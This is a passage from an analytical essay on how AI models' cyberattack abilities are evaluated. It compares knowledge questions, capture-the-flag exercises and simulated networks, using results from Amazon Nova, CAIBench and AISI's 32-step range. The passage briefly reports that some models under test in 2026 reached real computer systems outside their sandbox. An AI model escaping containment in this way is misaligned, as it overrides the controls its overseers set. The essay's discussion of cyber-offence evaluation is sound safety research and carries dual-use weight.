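Even the Active Site trial covered only harmless versions of the work. Cybersecurity is easier to test because an attack on a computer network takes place entirely on computers. An evaluator can build a closed simulation of the target, give a model an attacker's tools and let it try, then use a program to check whether the attack worked. Developers often give the same models written questions about security, so researchers can compare knowledge with performance much more directly than in biology.

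### Questions, exercises and simulated networks

Multiple-choice questions are the least realistic kind of cybersecurity test. Li and colleagues built WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions around the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, carrying out the attack, and keeping control afterwards. More than 60% of the questions concern the second stage, which they say is often the hardest, and only 20 concern the first. Many questions test more than recall because they ask the model to interpret program code or recorded network traffic, but the model never has to make anything work. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 55.3% on this set, compared with 82.2% in biology. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the cybersecurity score to about 40%.

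Isolated exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, are more realistic than multiple-choice questions. The evaluator hides a piece of text called a "flag" in a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and the model gets credit only if it retrieves the text. The model has no options to compare, and a blind guess has practically no chance of being right. But each exercise tests a narrow skill and reveals in advance that there is a weakness to find.

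Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, come closest to a real attack. They contain several connected machines, and the model has to use what it finds on one to reach the next. An early mistake can make every later step fail.

### Nova Premier knew more but solved no more exercises

Amazon tested Nova Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro, on public security questions and 40 capture-the-flag exercises. Krishna and colleagues report that Premier did clearly better than Pro on the questions but no better on the exercises. They conclude that greater knowledge "did not translate into a higher capacity to execute real-world attacks".

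The charts in Krishna and colleagues' report give no exact scores, but the scale for the knowledge questions runs only from 70% to 84%, so the gain was at most 14 points. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) later gave percentages for the exercises, comparing both models with a newer one. These percentages may come from a separate run, because the scale of the earlier exercise chart reaches 20%.

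| Model | Security knowledge | Exercises solved without guidance | Exercises solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | Lowest of the first two | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Nova Premier | Clearly above Nova Pro | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Level with earlier models or slightly above | 10% (4 of 40) | 15% (6 of 40) |

The exercises were too hard to show whether Nova Premier had improved. A model that solves one exercise in 40 could have a true success rate as high as 13%, so even a severalfold improvement might have gone unnoticed. Amazon also counted only exercises that a model solved in a single response, which is weak elicitation.

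Safeguards may also explain part of the result. In one exercise, content filters stopped Nova Premier before it produced a working attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its unfinished answers to the cryptography exercises probably reflect safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the exercises show that the released model would not finish some attacks, but not whether it could. That contradicts their conclusion that the model's capacity had not grown.

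Nova 2.0 Lite shows the opposite pattern, with similar knowledge but three more exercises solved, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The 2026 report suggests that the model's failures on harder exercises show a natural fit with education and defence, but a lack of skill is a simpler explanation, since the model often identified a weakness and then failed to build a working attack.

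Even with these problems, Amazon had better evidence about cyberattacks than about chemical weapons. It could compare a rise in a model's security knowledge with the model's attempt at the task, whereas its automated chemistry tests (WMDP and a later set about images of chemicals) consisted only of questions.

### When does a knowledge score predict performance?

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), from the security company Alias Robotics, is a larger comparison. It combines question sets with exercises, simulated networks and contests in which a model defends its own systems while attacking an opponent's. Models scored about 70% on the knowledge questions, 20% to 40% in the contests and 22% on exercises involving robots. The researchers conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend.

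The gap between these averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on how hard the designers made each test. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on questions, and 10%, 20% and 30% in contests. Each model scores exactly 50 points lower in contests, so the question scores predict the contest scores perfectly despite the gap. A developer that uses a knowledge test as a substitute for testing the task itself needs to know whether models with higher knowledge scores also perform the task better, and a difference in averages doesn't show that.

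Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also describe the question sets as saturated at about 70%, which is more damaging to knowledge tests. If the leading models all score about the same, the questions can't predict which will do better in a contest. The study also found that contest results varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well a model matched its surrounding software, which lets it run commands and keep track of its work. Multiple-choice tests leave this software out. Alias Robotics makes such software, so it has an interest in the finding, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says its own simple set-up understates what models can do.

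Models can also approach the maximum score on a knowledge test long before their practical ability peaks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a review published in April 2025, describes a question test about attackers' skills on which DeepSeek-R1 got over 90% right. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before that month. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such exercises 73% of the time. AISI may never have tested DeepSeek-R1, and the two tests cover different skills. Still, a test with less than 10 points left for improvement could hardly have registered a change that large.

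### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Even expert-level exercises test skills one at a time. To see whether models could combine them, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to reach a protected database and extract sensitive data, and nine milestones mark its progress. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

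In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

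Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be chance. But a single success shows that a model can complete this attack under these conditions. No score on a knowledge test could show that, because a model might know everything relevant and still lose track of its work or fail to recover from an error.

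Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, then

chance of completing the attack = *p*³²

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it completes the attack 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60% of the time. The formula is rough, because steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry. With 96.3% per step and no retries, a model would average about 18 steps, fewer than the 22 that AISI observed. But the formula helps explain why models that perform similarly on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones. The trade publication UC Today noted that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level exercises, which was broadly comparable to its rivals, but stood out on the simulated network.

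Short exercises are also becoming too easy to show the limits of the most capable models. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's set of isolated exercises, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle.

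AISI used only two simulated networks, so its results could depend on quirks in their design. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this with 1,148 automatically built networks based on 287 attack sequences. Models fell short after gaining initial access, which suggests that breaking into one machine is a poor guide to the rest of an attack. They also did better when given more information about the task, so a test's instructions affect its result, as a question's wording does. These networks are also limited, because they contain only publicly known weaknesses and each attack follows a single path from one machine to the next.

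### What the simulation leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks defensive software that real networks often have. The model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and it starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore limits its claim to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks, and says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

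Each feature a test omits leaves a gap in the argument that a high score means the model is dangerous, but evaluators can add most of these features and run the test again. AISI plans to use networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) already adds defenders, who get 30 minutes to prepare before the attack begins. CAIBench's contests also include an opponent, but not the staff and routines of a real company.

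A model can also fail a simulation before it reaches the part that tests a particular ability. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second network, which includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An evaluator who recorded only the failure, and not where the model got stuck, could have drawn that conclusion anyway.

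Simulations do not show a model's marginal risk either, because they leave out who would use the model and what other tools those people have.

### Why biology cannot simply copy this

Cost and time are the most obvious obstacles. A simulated network is software, so an evaluator can copy it, reset it after each attempt and reuse it for the next model. AISI published results for a second version of Mythos Preview about a month after the first. A laboratory trial like Active Site's is far slower because participants must wait for living cells to grow, and each model needs a new trial with new participants. Adding participants does not remove the problem. Amazon's contractor had nearly 800 in its study of Nova 2.0 Lite, but the improvement it found was in planning an attack.

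A cheaper alternative would be to simulate the laboratory, as Sequitur Research did for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is less reliable than simulating a network, which can run the same software as a real one, so an attack that works in the simulation may work on a real machine for the same reason. A simulated laboratory has to predict how cells and microbes would behave, so it can only be as accurate as its designers' knowledge. It is least reliable for the unexpected failures that make laboratory work hard.

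Testing whether a model can carry out the whole task is also safer in cybersecurity than in biology. A cyberattack inside a closed network harms nobody if the network really is closed, but evaluators can't assume it is, because in 2026 some models under test reached real computer systems. In biology, completing the task would produce dangerous material, which could escape or be misused even if the test went as planned. Publishing the tests also carries risk. Li and colleagues found that most concerns about sensitive content in WMDP centred on biology and chemistry. Public exercises built around known software weaknesses are safer because the software company can often repair them, whereas nobody can repair people's vulnerability to a disease in the same way.

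The law also treats the two fields differently. A computer's owner can authorise an attack on it, which is how companies legally test their own security. No one can authorise building a biological weapon as a test, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the national laws that implement it prohibit making one. Evaluators can legally work with harmless substitutes, but these are again proxies, so evaluators need evidence that success with the substitute would carry over to the dangerous version.

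AISI's simulation tests whether the model can carry out an attack itself, whereas in most biological scenarios a person has to follow the model's advice in the laboratory. Biological tests can also have the model do the task when the work is done on a computer. SecureBio's *ABC-Bench*, for example, has models use biological software. Automated laboratories could extend this approach to some physical steps, though only with harmless materials and only as fast as the organisms grow.
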